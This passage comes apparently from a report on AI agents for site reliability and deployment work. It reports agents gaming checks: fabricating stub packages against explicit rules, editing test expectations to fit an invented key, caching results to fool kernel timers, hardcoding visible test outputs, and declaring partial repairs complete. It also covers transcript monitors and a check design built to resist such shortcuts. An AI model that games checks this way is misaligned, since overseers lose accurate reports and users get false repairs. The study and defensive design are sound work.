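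Agents often found the fault quickly, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, with an hour available. In 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of those 1,638 runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent had made the right repair and harmed nothing, but the service was still unhealthy, for example because a backlog was still draining or the agent had not cleaned up damaged records. In nearly all the other failed runs, the agent failed a safety check, sometimes by changing a setting again after getting it right.

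Partial repairs were especially easy to mistake for complete ones. In 595 runs on the twelve tasks with more than one fault, the agent carried out only part of the repair. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these runs, but only 15 passed. An agent in the shop could make the same mistake by fixing only the fault that caused the alert and taking the alert stopping as proof that nothing else is wrong.

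Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need to know when to stop. Among runs with a complete repair, 72% passed if the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, compared with 19% if it took ten minutes or more. The pattern held within eleven of twelve tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't explain it. But the delay may not cause the failures, because an agent that still sees errors has a reason to keep working and is also more likely to fail.

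More reasoning didn't help much. Among eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost of a run increased 2.3 times. This suggests that a team would gain more from giving its agent a proper test for recovery than from paying for more reasoning.

### Sixty faults in an hour

The benchmarks so far give an agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* instead injects about sixty faults over an hour, then no new ones for half an hour. On average about six faults are active at once, with a peak of ten or eleven. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes with the alert history and the agent's own notes, and the agent has to work out which alerts belong together.

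For each fault, let a, b and c be 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent grouped its alerts correctly, located its cause and repaired it. The score is

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

where d is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation and 0 otherwise. An agent that located every fault and repaired none would score 67. The highest score was 41.3, for a method called Keep-agent that groups alerts by fixed rules and asks a model for a diagnosis and a repair plan. Repairs contributed only about 0.2 of those points, because it handled a single fault from start to finish. Another method, ORBIT, scored 25.6 without taking any action at all.

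The highest rate of verified repair was 2.4%, achieved by a script with no language model. The rate is low partly because faults last only four to twelve minutes, so an agent that starts every two minutes may have only two or three chances. In one run, Claude Code found the right service but first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's policy rejected. It began the correct rollback about two minutes before the fault expired, which was too late.

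ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, repaired 50.0% of faults in runs with five faults, 18.3% with ten, and 0.6% with about sixty. In the shorter runs, each fault also stayed active until the end, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of faults. ReAct's overall score fell much less sharply, from 38.9 to 25.4.

For its comparison with a run without an agent, *SRE-Marathon* counts the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds. In 7 of 19 combinations of method and model, the result was above 100%, so users were worse off with the agent. These methods used Kimi K2.5, except for the script:

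| Method | Actions in three runs | Faults repaired | Degradation compared with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG (one model call each time, using retrieved telemetry) | 68 | 0% | 150.5% |
| OpsMem (a diagnosis method with a memory of past failures) | 5 | 0% | 124.3% |
| Runbook (the script) | 179 | 2.4% | 111.0% |
| ORBIT (keeps a record of incidents between calls) | 0 | 0% | 92.8% |
| Keep-agent | 69 | 1.7% | 92.1% |
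| ReAct | 46 | 0.6% | 86.9% |

ORBIT did nothing, so its figure should be 100%. The seven-point difference must come from variation between runs, and the benchmark has only one recording without an agent for comparison. OpsMem's 124.3% could mean that five actions did serious harm, or that the variation is larger than ORBIT's figure suggests. Small differences from 100% therefore aren't evidence of help or harm. RAG's result is more worrying because RAG took 68 actions and repaired nothing. Nearly half of those actions were on services with no active fault.

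A shop should still want this kind of measurement, because a count of repaired faults can't show whether users are better off. The script had the highest repair rate in the benchmark, yet users may have been worse off with it than with nobody in charge.

### Why the scores don't belong in one ranking

The three newest benchmarks differ in almost everything that affects a score:

| | SREGym | Incident-Arena | SRE-Marathon |
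|---|---|---|---|
| Faults at once | Usually one | One to three | About six on average |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Until the fault expires, after 4 to 12 minutes |
| Agent's permissions | Any Kubernetes command | A few changes, depending on the task | 19 tools, with a policy that rejects some uses |
| Models | Three, including GPT-5.4 | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra | Two inexpensive ones |
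| Highest success rate | 78.5% mitigated | 64.3% passed both gates | 2.4% repaired |

Incident-Arena tests newer and stronger models, but its test is stricter, so the last row doesn't show that agents became worse between May and October 2026. Kimi K2.5 is the only model in both SREGym and SRE-Marathon. As part of STRATUS, it mitigated about 40% of SREGym's problems, while no method using it repaired more than 2.3% of SRE-Marathon's faults. The agent around the model, the time limit, the number of faults and the definition of success all changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the difference.

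The percentages also have different denominators. DBA-Bench counts safe repairs of databases, and R2Act counts valid choices from a list. SRE-Marathon's score of 41.3 isn't a success rate. Converting the results to a common scale wouldn't help, because a team would still have to decide how to weigh a restart that clears an alert against a lasting repair.

Even within one benchmark, the ranking of agents may depend on which tasks or faults are used. In Incident-Arena, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, and for the runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5, from 39% to 69%. With only 20 tasks, a different selection could reverse their order. ReAct's score on one of SRE-Marathon's applications ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 depending on which faults the random schedule produced. The benchmark compares methods fairly by giving them all the same schedule, but the results don't show which method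 would do best on a different one.

The more useful comparisons apply two definitions of success to the same runs, so the agent, model and faults stay constant and only the definition changes the result. The two success rates were 71% and 38% in Incident-Arena, and 78.5% and 54.8% for STRATUS in SREGym.

### Inability and gaming

Most of the failures in these benchmarks look like inability or poor judgment. A low score isn't evidence of gaming, because an agent gains nothing by failing a check. In SRE-Marathon, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted a service with an active fault, but the agent used the wrong remedy and never repaired the fault. No method in SRE-Marathon attempted a forbidden operation.

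Gaming is more likely to be hidden among the passes than among the failures, and a pass doesn't show what the agent intended. An agent that clears an ITBench alert by restarting a program may have exploited a weak check, or it may have believed the restart was a repair.

Fu and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a false report could have earned credit. They modified one task so that a hidden process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. The agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault, and the diagnosis check gave credit for the answer "resolved". The agent reported success in 11 of 17 runs. In each of the 11, it had tested the database successfully just before the fault returned, so it was overconfident after one check rather than lying. The outcome gate failed all 11 runs because it kept measuring.

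They also had four language models read the records of the main runs and rate how suspicious each one was. "Exploit" here means that the agent apparently planned to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for example by deliberately substituting a temporary recovery for a lasting one. "Suspicious" covers milder behaviour, such as looking for solution files, and most of it didn't affect the result. These are the ratings for the 2,272 runs that all four judges scored:

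| Judge | Honest | Suspicious | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 20.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.6% | 27.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.7% | 65.1% | 3.2% |

Even the strictest judge found exploits in only about 73 runs, while 782 runs failed because a repair didn't last, so most temporary repairs were probably mistakes rather than exploits. But the judges disagreed widely about milder cases. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.12 to 0.67, far below the 0.90 between SREGym's judge and its expert. They agreed more about which runs were more suspicious than others. The exploit rate is therefore best reported as a range, from 0% to 3.2%. That range leaves out about a quarter of the runs, mostly because at least one judge refused to rate them.

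The range also depends on how Fu and colleagues built the test. An earlier version had allowed an agent to attack the grading system. Before the main experiment, they had other agents look for ways to cheat and then closed the gaps. They also hid the checks from the agents being tested. The shop's agent, by contrast, can read `checkout_latency` and the SLO file, so it would know which measurements it has to satisfy.

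## What do agents do when passing the check is easier than doing the work?

Incident-Arena's designers hid their checks from the agents, and their strictest judge rated only 3.2% of runs as exploits. Other researchers have studied programs and agents that could see at least part of the check, or that had no honest way to pass it. The oldest of this evidence predates language models and comes from automated program repair, in which a program looks for a change to faulty source code that makes the failing tests pass.

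### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg, a well-known repair program, used a genetic search like the one in the wing example, and scored each modified version of a faulty program by how many tests it passed. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those patches and the patches from two similar systems, RSRepair and AE:

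| System | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a patch that gives correct output on every test | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Much of the first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, came from tests that didn't check the program's output, only that it ended with exit code 0, which means "no error". A program that stopped immediately could therefore pass. The second drop came from gaps in the tests. GenProg produced 110 patches that did pass every test, but 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or inserting a command to leave a function early. Some patches removed features people wanted, and some introduced security vulnerabilities.

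Deleting code is an easy way to stop a crash, and the score doesn't fall if the tests hardly cover the deleted feature. To find out how much GenProg's elaborate search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality. It passed the tests on 27 defects and correctly repaired 3 of them, at least as many as any of the other systems.

They also reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, this time with corrected tests that caught each bad patch. It found no patches. The corrected tests ruled out the bad patches, but GenProg couldn't construct correct ones. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) notes that two newer systems did find correct patches, which lay outside the set of changes GenProg, RSRepair and AE could make. GenProg's score also gave its search little guidance, because most defects caused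 only one test to fail and the score stayed flat until a patch passed every test.

A team that corrects its service-level indicator should expect its agent's success rate to fall at first. If the agent lacks permission to make the real repair, a stricter check will reveal this but won't enable the agent to make it.

GenProg had no information about what the tests were for, so its deletions show only what search does with a weak check. Qi and colleagues point out that a test suite may suit human developers but not an automated system with less context. A language model has much more of that context than GenProg did.

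### A static check and a real import

Repository deployment agents do work that is close to operations. They install a software project's dependencies and try to get it running. *SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the success that three specialised tools reported with an independent verdict on the same 100 Python projects. For the verdict, an agent called the Prosecutor inspects the finished environment and lists suspected faults with evidence. A second agent, the Judge, then runs its own commands to confirm or dismiss each fault.

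The tools' own reports overstated success rates by 23 to 52 percentage points. The gap was largest for EnvBench. Its static check, which reads the code for missing packages without running anything, passed 90% of projects, but only 38% passed when the Prosecutor actually tried to import the packages. At least 58% of the environments that passed the static check therefore failed the import test.

The 38% equals EnvBench's overall pass rate in the comparison, and the Prosecutor also tries documented commands and runs the tests, so failed imports may not explain the whole gap. Zhou and colleagues also designed the procedure, and their own system, SetupX, came first under it with 92%. Still, the direction of the result is unsurprising, since a program can name a package correctly and fail to load it.

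Nothing in this comparison suggests that the tools gamed anything. They stopped when a weak check passed, as many agents did in Incident-Arena.

### When the required package can't be obtained

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, an Uppsala University project report dated 19 November, Matter (2026) tested what deployment agents do when an honest setup is impossible. Matter wrote four small projects, each needing a package that the agent can't get. For example, one package is on a password-protected private server, and another is available only from a vendor after registration. The tests need the package, so they can pass only if the agent invents a substitute or changes the tests. Matter therefore counted every run that ended with passing tests as a fabrication.

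The experiments used two deployment agents, SetupX and Repo2Run. In the first runs, no rule forbade substitutes. The agents tried to install the package, failed, and wrote a stub, a stand-in that has the right names but doesn't do what the original does. Almost every run ended this way across models from four developers, and both systems mostly reported success. Repo2Run checks only that the tests can load, not that they pass.

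Agents didn't write a stub when they could find the real component. Matter removed a component from each of three real projects, and SetupX recovered all three components from public sources. In a fourth project, Matter added a security test that depended on a secret key. SetupX searched for the key, tried to guess it, and then invented one. It wrote a package that returned the invented key and changed the test's expected answer to match.

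Matter then added a rule to SetupX's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives at every step. The rule forbade the agent from writing a substitute for a missing package and told it to report instead that it couldn't configure the environment. All 16 runs without the rule fabricated the package, compared with 15 of the 24 runs with it. Of the other nine, five refused and four ran out of steps. The improvement is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005), but most runs still broke the rule.

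The same rule had less effect in the project's documentation, where 21 of 24 runs fabricated the package, compared with all 24 when the file contained neutral text. Many agents never opened the file, but when Matter showed it to them at the first step, 9 of 12 still fabricated the package. In a parallel group with the rule in the prompt, all 12 fabricated it, so the benefit of putting the rule in the prompt was not consistent even within this study.

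The agents' notes show that some of them understood the rule. One wrote that it was not allowed to create a stub, checked whether the private server was reachable, and then decided to write the package anyway, calling this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround." Another quoted the rule, acknowledged that it should report failure, and then described the stub as providing a dependency the project needed. Such notes may not reveal why these agents fabricated the package, but the reason can't be that nobody told them not to.

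To test remedies separately, Matter built a simpler agent, MinimalSetupAgent, with one tool for running commands and one for finishing. It faced more realistic versions of two of the projects, because an earlier agent had remarked that the project looked like a test. These are the fabricated runs out of 16 for each model:

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
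| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A general policy against reward hacking | 16 | 16 |
| The general policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| A policy that names substitute packages | 14 | 3 |
| That policy and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| A direct rule, the reporting tool, and an end to the run after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool without a policy or rule. A general policy without the tool was also useless. A direct rule naming the forbidden behaviour helped, and it helped Qwen far more when the agent could also report the problem. With only the rule, Qwen fabricated the package in three runs and worked until the 60-step limit in the other 13. With the rule and a reporting tool that ended the run, Qwen reported failure in 15 runs and ran out of steps in one.

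The remedies didn't make the agents give up on feasible work. A third project could be set up with a documented script, and the agents completed it every time with no false reports. Asking the agents to report whether the tests passed, rather than to make them pass, had no effect on fabrication, which occurred in all 24 runs under either wording.

There were no fabrications in 16 runs, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). For Qwen, the difference from using the direct rule alone could be chance (p = 0.11). The experiment covers two models and two impossible projects, and Matter didn't test the reporting tool and the direct rule together without the automatic stop.

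The remedy also transferred only partly to the other systems, which Matter tested with Qwen. Without it, 15 of 16 runs in each system fabricated the package. Adding the full remedy in each system's existing command format reduced this to 7 in SetupX, but in Repo2Run all 16 runs fabricated the package. Matter then offered every action, including the report, as a structured tool call, as in MinimalSetupAgent. SetupX's count fell to 0, but Repo2Run's fell only to 13. Repo2Run stopped fabricating packages only after Matter also replaced its prompt, which stresses passing the tests, and removed a reminder to run them that appeared after every step. Matter made these two changes together, so either could have been the important one.

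Matter cites an earlier benchmark, ImpossibleBench, with similar results. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 passed this way in 66% of the tasks set in real code repositories. It still violated the specification in 54% when told to stop and report such conflicts, but in only 9% when it could ask a person for help.

### Objectives that measure speed

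Agents that improve a working system have a different incentive to game the check, because they can always score a little higher. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows that optimizing for a score can work well. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how an engineer gives it instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. A language model proposes changes, the evaluator scores the results, and only correct programs with top scores go back into the pool for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, so the evaluator is a fitness function in the original sense of the term.

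One of the programs AlphaEvolve found helps Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the program had been in production for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the program reduces stranded resources. When a machine's memory is full, its unused processor capacity is stranded because no more jobs fit on the machine. Better combinations of jobs leave less of either resource idle.

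Agents that optimise code for graphics processors (GPUs) also work towards a measured objective, usually the running time of a small program called a kernel. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes how some of them lowered the measured time without making the calculation faster. The benchmark ran each kernel repeatedly in a timing loop, so an agent could save the first answer and return it on later rounds. Other agents returned an object that looked like a result but delayed the calculation until the benchmark compared it with the correct answer, after the timing had ended.

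In *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), an agent studied how the validator tested the program and then changed the source code to suit those conditions. *PERFOPT-Bench* concedes that gaming the test is hard to distinguish from legitimate optimization, because fitting a program to its real workload can be sound engineering. It proposes asking whether the improvement would survive if somebody replaced the test data with equivalent data. In the shop, a faster code path for single-item orders would survive if most real orders have one item, but one built for the particular order that a monitoring program places every minute would not.

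AlphaEvolve and the GPU benchmarks all reject programs that give wrong answers, so a correctness check doesn't explain the different outcomes. Three other differences probably matter more:

- **Control over the measurement.** A rule that chooses a machine for each job can't change how much memory the machine has or how Google counts idle processors. A GPU kernel runs inside the timed loop, and in *SOL-ExecBench* some of the agents' code was still running during the correctness check.
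- **The data.** Borg's program had to work on a year of real jobs. The timing loop used the same input again and again, which made a saved answer worth having.
- **Human review.** VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve's solution for Borg is short, readable code that engineers can interpret and debug. They could have noticed a rule that exploited the evaluator.

The 0.7% is the company's own figure, and a successful result doesn't prove that the evaluator couldn't be gamed. AlphaEvolve might well produce the same tricks as other agents if an engineer gave it a carelessly written timing loop.

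Later benchmarks separate the measurement from the agent's code. *SOL-ExecBench* moves the data to a new place in memory on every round, so a program can't use the old address to look up a saved answer. *HPCAgent-Bench* (October 2026) uses an external judge to time each submission on inputs the agent can't see. The judge counts a speedup only if it is statistically significant, which prevents an agent from claiming a lucky reading as an improvement.

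The shop's agent could use a similar trick by making the checkout answer "order received" after 50 ms and taking the payment later. `checkout_latency` would return HEALTHY even though the payment service was as slow as before. This design is reasonable if shoppers soon learn whether their payment succeeded, but deceptive if failed payments go unreported. The function can't distinguish these cases because its timer, like the benchmark's, stops before the work is done.

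### How often agents cheat in long coding tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents try to bypass a verifier during long projects. Its 20 tasks, such as writing a C compiler or a copy of the chat service Slack, would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Most tasks include visible tests that the agent can use, but stricter hidden checks decide the result. Thirteen combinations of agent and model attempted each task five times, for 1,300 runs, and none solved as many as 30% of the tasks.

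The researchers used a language model to help review the record of every run. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards a bypass, such as probing the verifier or reading a solution file. In 10.2% (132 runs), it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass, and none of those runs earned credit.

In one run, GPT-5.5 worked on the compiler for about 500 steps, then stopped implementing the missing language features and instead wrote code that printed the answers the visible tests expected. The verifier scanned for such shortcuts, found this one, and set the score to zero.

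The rates vary widely by model. Among the models with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The software around the model also matters. In a closer analysis of failures on half the tasks, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures under one agent program, Terminus 2, and 24% under another, Codex. The 57% figure comes from only 42 failures, but Matter's results with Repo2Run also suggest that the same model can behave very differently in different setups.

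Attempted exploits also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest attempts on the same task. An agent under pressure to finish therefore has a reason to look for a shortcut, even when it could do the task honestly.

Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because the review could find only exploits that left some trace. The finding that no bypass succeeded has the same limitation, since an exploit that escaped both the verifier and the review would look like an honest pass.

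*SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible tests and on hidden tests that check how features work together, rather than judging the agent's behaviour. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points for projects over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means that the program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. More capable models had smaller gaps. However, a weak model can also produce a gap by honestly misunderstanding how features interact, so the gap overstates gaming by an unknown amount.

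Unlike these studies, *The Verification Horizon*, by the team that develops the Qwen models, shows what happens when developers train a model on the results of a weak check. In one analysis of the team's training runs, agents looked up the original solution in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that tampered with the evaluation program passed only 41.5% of the time. If a model earns a reward for every pass, training will tend to reinforce looking up the solution but not tampering.

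The team then trained a model with a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Reviewers added new patterns to the monitor as the model discovered new tricks. These are the averages over three coding benchmarks:

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
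| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Anyone who compared the two models by total pass rate would have chosen the one that actually did the work less often. A team that compares operations agents by how often they turn an SLI green could make the same mistake.

The result comes from one developer's own model. The monitor that guided the training also graded the results, so any shortcuts the model learned that the monitor can't detect would appear in the table as honest passes.

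### How much of this applies to a live service

SREGym tested agents on incidents and SWE-Marathon tested agents on coding, and both included Claude Code and Codex. The agents' habits could carry over from one kind of work to the other, but how often they appear probably won't, because that depends heavily on the model, the task and the surrounding software.

Some tasks in operations are impossible. If the shop's card processor has an outage, the shop's agent can't end it. The agent can't write a stub either, because it has no permission to change the code. But it can change the configuration, and payment companies commonly offer a test system that accepts made-up cards and moves no money. Suppose the agent directs the checkout to such a system, which approves every order. Response times and availability would look perfect and completed orders would recover, but the shop would be shipping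 goods that nobody had paid for.

Matter's experiments suggest that a rule naming this particular substitution would help, as would an easy way for the agent to hand the incident to a person. We can't infer from them how likely an agent is to make the substitution, because some of Matter's agents justified their stubs by saying they were in a test environment, and an agent that knows it is handling real money may be more careful.

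A coding benchmark usually grades the work once, whereas a live shop's accounts will eventually show that no money arrived. However, SWE-Marathon had hidden tests and a review of every run, and a shop has neither unless it builds them. The shop's agent can also read the health definition, and a fast shortcut is even more attractive while the shop is losing orders during an incident than it is in a coding task.

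These studies include no observed case of an operations agent gaming the health check of a live commercial service. The agent that deleted backups to free disk space, described at the Engelberg retreat, comes close, but the account is an anecdote about an unnamed company. Matter also mentions a case in which agents with impossible tasks looked for workarounds and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were trying to complete their own tasks, not to keep Hugging Face healthy.

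A company could have gamed repairs without knowing it, because its records would list them as resolved incidents. To find one, an engineer has to reopen closed incidents and check what the agent did. If 3% of the repairs were gamed, roughly the highest estimate for Incident-Arena, the engineer would need to review about 100 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

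## How can a definition of health be made harder to game?

An engineer who reviews closed incidents finds a gamed repair only after the harm is done. The shop can reject many such repairs at the time if its definition of health combines checks that each catch what the others miss.

### Five responses to one incident

Suppose a new release of the checkout fails to close some of its connections to the payment company. About two hours after a restart, the checkout reaches the company's limit on open connections, and half of all payments fail. In a busy minute, that is 50 of 1,000 requests. The agent could respond in five ways:

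- do nothing;
- restart the checkout every 90 minutes, one copy at a time, so that it never reaches the limit;
- refuse all payment requests;
- direct the checkout to the payment company's test system, a stub that takes no real payments and has no connection limit;
- roll back the release.

The restart loop is a reasonable mitigation for an afternoon, but only the rollback justifies closing the incident.

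The shop's first check is the success ratio, which requires 99.9% of valid requests to succeed. Doing nothing fails this check because only 95% of valid requests succeed, and every other option passes.

A paired indicator is a second measurement, chosen so that shortcuts that improve one of the two make the other worse. The number of completed purchases pairs well with the success ratio, because refusing payments raises the ratio to 100% but cuts purchases to zero. The test system would fill the shop's own database with orders marked as paid, so the shop should count only orders with a matching charge in the payment company's records of real payments, which the agent can't write to.

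This check needs an expected number of purchases, for example at least 90% of the number in the same period last week. There are about 500 purchases in five busy minutes, and random variation in this week's and last week's counts would make a healthy checkout fail the check about 5% of the time. Over 30 minutes, that chance falls below 1 in 10,000. The agent therefore has to wait half an hour for a reliable answer, and a public holiday can still cause a false alarm.

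A definition of health can limit side effects by checking the agent's configuration changes against a list of permitted ones. The shop could put the payment company's address off limits and forbid the agent to restrict a route below its usual traffic. The list needs a range for each setting as well as its name, because an agent can change the right setting by too much. This happened in 57 of the 439 failed runs in Incident-Arena for which Fu and colleagues had a record of the forbidden change. In 261, the agent changed a different subsystem from the faulty one. Agents can't be relied on to guess such limits. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

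A list also blocks good repairs that nobody foresaw. If the payment company has an outage, switching to a backup company means changing the same protected address, so the agent has to ask a person.

To catch the restart loop, the shop has to watch the checkout while the agent can't intervene. Incident-Arena stops the agent's program before grading, and starts grading at the beginning of a new traffic cycle so that the agent can't choose a favourable moment. The shop could suspend its agent's write access, restart the checkout, and measure the success ratio again after three hours of fresh traffic. The restart would expose repairs that exist only in running programs, such as a rollback that the agent never saved in the stored configuration. But it would also close the leaked connections, so the leak would show up only in the traffic that follows. Three hours is a long time to leave an incident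 open. Replaying recorded traffic at high speed in a test environment would be quicker, but it would reveal the leak only if that environment had the same connection limit.

Finally, the shop can use test purchases that the agent can't recognise. A program places them at random times from ordinary-looking accounts, confirms that a real charge appears, and then cancels the order. The agent may know that such purchases exist, but it can't single them out for special treatment. When half of payments fail, five test purchases have a 97% chance of including a failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the shop would need about 300 for a similar chance, so these purchases are useful mainly for detecting large failures and for hours with few real shoppers.

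This is how each check, used alone, would judge the five responses:

| Check | Do nothing | Restart loop | Refuse payments | Use the test system | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success ratio | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Purchases with a real charge | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Limits on side effects | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Success ratio after a restart and three hours without the agent | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
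| Five hidden purchases | Reject (97% of the time) | Accept | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Counting purchases and watching the system without the agent would together be enough for these five cases. The other checks are still worth having because they fail in different circumstances and some are faster. Comparing configurations takes seconds, while counting purchases takes half an hour.

### Protecting the checks

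The agent could defeat all of these checks by editing them, so the definition and its monitors should run under an account that the agent can't write to. Incident-Arena lets agents query metrics and logs through a read-only interface and blocks direct access to the stored data. This protects the data only after it is stored. An agent that controls the checkout also controls much of the data the checkout emits and could make it log less, which is another reason to take the purchase count from the payment company. An agent that can't edit the definition also can't correct a threshold that it finds is wrong.

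When data are missing, Incident-Arena fails the run. That suits a benchmark, but in a live shop a false "unhealthy" could lead the agent to change a working checkout. The shop's function should return "unknown" and call a person. The agent must get no credit for an "unknown" result, or it could avoid failing by cutting off the data.

With these rules, the whole definition looks like this:

```
function checkout_health(now):
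    if any data source has sent nothing for 2 minutes
       or anyone has edited a check since the incident began:
        call a person
        return UNKNOWN
    if a setting outside the permitted list has changed
       or a permitted setting is outside its range:
        return UNHEALTHY
    for the 30 minutes before now:
        success   = successful requests / valid requests
        purchases = orders with a matching real charge
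    if success < 99.9%
       or purchases < 90% of the same period last week
       or a hidden purchase failed:
        return UNHEALTHY
    return HEALTHY
```

The agent runs the health check half an hour after acting, to learn whether the mitigation worked. A separate program runs it again after the restart and three hours without the agent, to decide whether the incident can close. A latency limit would be one more condition in the check.

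Unknown verdicts also affect how the shop should report its agent's success. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes an audit of a benchmark by Gao and Zhou that gives the score as a range,

P / N to (P + U) / N

where P is the number of runs whose stored evidence supports a pass, U the number with too little evidence to tell, and N the total. If the shop's agent has 70 healthy, 20 unhealthy and 10 unknown verdicts, it has repaired between 70% and 80% of incidents.

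### No credit beyond "good enough"

Every threshold in `checkout_health` is a satisficing target, so the agent gains nothing by doing better than it requires. Error budgets apply the same idea to people. In O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, engineers with an error budget stop aiming for zero outages and use the allowed failures to release features faster.

Google found that exceeding an availability target can do harm. Its Chubby service provides locks, which programs on different machines use to coordinate their work. Worldwide outages of Chubby were so rare that other teams built services that couldn't function without it. Google began taking Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when real failures hadn't brought its availability down to the target. These planned outages exposed such dependencies soon after teams created them. This account comes from the original edition of *Site Reliability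 Engineering*, which Google has since rewritten completely, so the practice may have changed.

An operations agent would treat the planned outage as an incident and try to end it, unless its definition of health made an exception. If its target also had an upper limit, the agent might have to cause failures to stay below it. People should probably schedule such outages themselves.

With a satisficing target, which the agent only has to meet, it has no reason to keep improving a checkout that is already healthy. But it could still meet the target success ratio by refusing all payments, just as it could with a rollback.

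Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is a theoretical method for choosing among good-enough actions. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, presents it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what on-call engineers did in past incidents. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often the engineers chose it. It imitates the engineers when q = 1, and always picks the highest-scoring action they ever took when q is close enough to 0.

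The benefit is a limit on how often it can choose any action a:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Suppose engineers refused all payments in 1 of 1,000 incidents. An agent that maximises the success ratio might refuse them every time, but a 0.1-quantilizer would do so in at most 1 of 100 incidents. Its expected harm is also at most 10 times that of the engineers' choices. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from higher-scoring actions, but its expected harm can be up to 100 times that of the engineers' choices.

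Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when this protection holds. Let U be the score and I everything of value that it leaves out, so that the true result is U + I. If the score can only overrate actions (I is never positive) and the trusted actions have an average I of at least −k, then

average true result ≥ average score − k / q

The success ratio overrates refusing payments, but it can also underrate a good action. For example, errors can continue for several minutes after a correct repair while a queue drains. Carey proves that quantilizing guarantees nothing if the score can underrate actions without limit.

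MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, possibly because the added risk multiplies with each choice. The formula allows each choice to be up to 1/q times as likely as under D, so with q = 0.1 a harmful sequence of five actions can be up to 100,000 times as likely as it was among the engineers. To avoid this, a team would have to apply the method to whole plans rather than single commands.

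Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car earned points for being far to the right, so the optimising agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The optimising agents gamed the score in all three games, and the quantilizers achieved better true results. But imitating the demonstrations worked slightly better than quantilizing in two of the games, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee. The experiments are therefore better evidence for staying close to trusted behaviour than for quantilizing in particular.

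*Embedded Agency* raises the harder question of where a trusted distribution comes from. The shop may have had only three similar incidents. It could ask a language model for 20 possible remedies and choose at random between the best two, but this helps only if most of the model's proposals are sound. In Matter's experiments, almost every agent without a rule against it invented the missing package, so a random choice among those agents' proposals would nearly always have picked another invented package. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also doubts that making agents optimise less is worthwhile, because it expects performance to fall too far when the restriction weakens all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part.

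### Testing the definition

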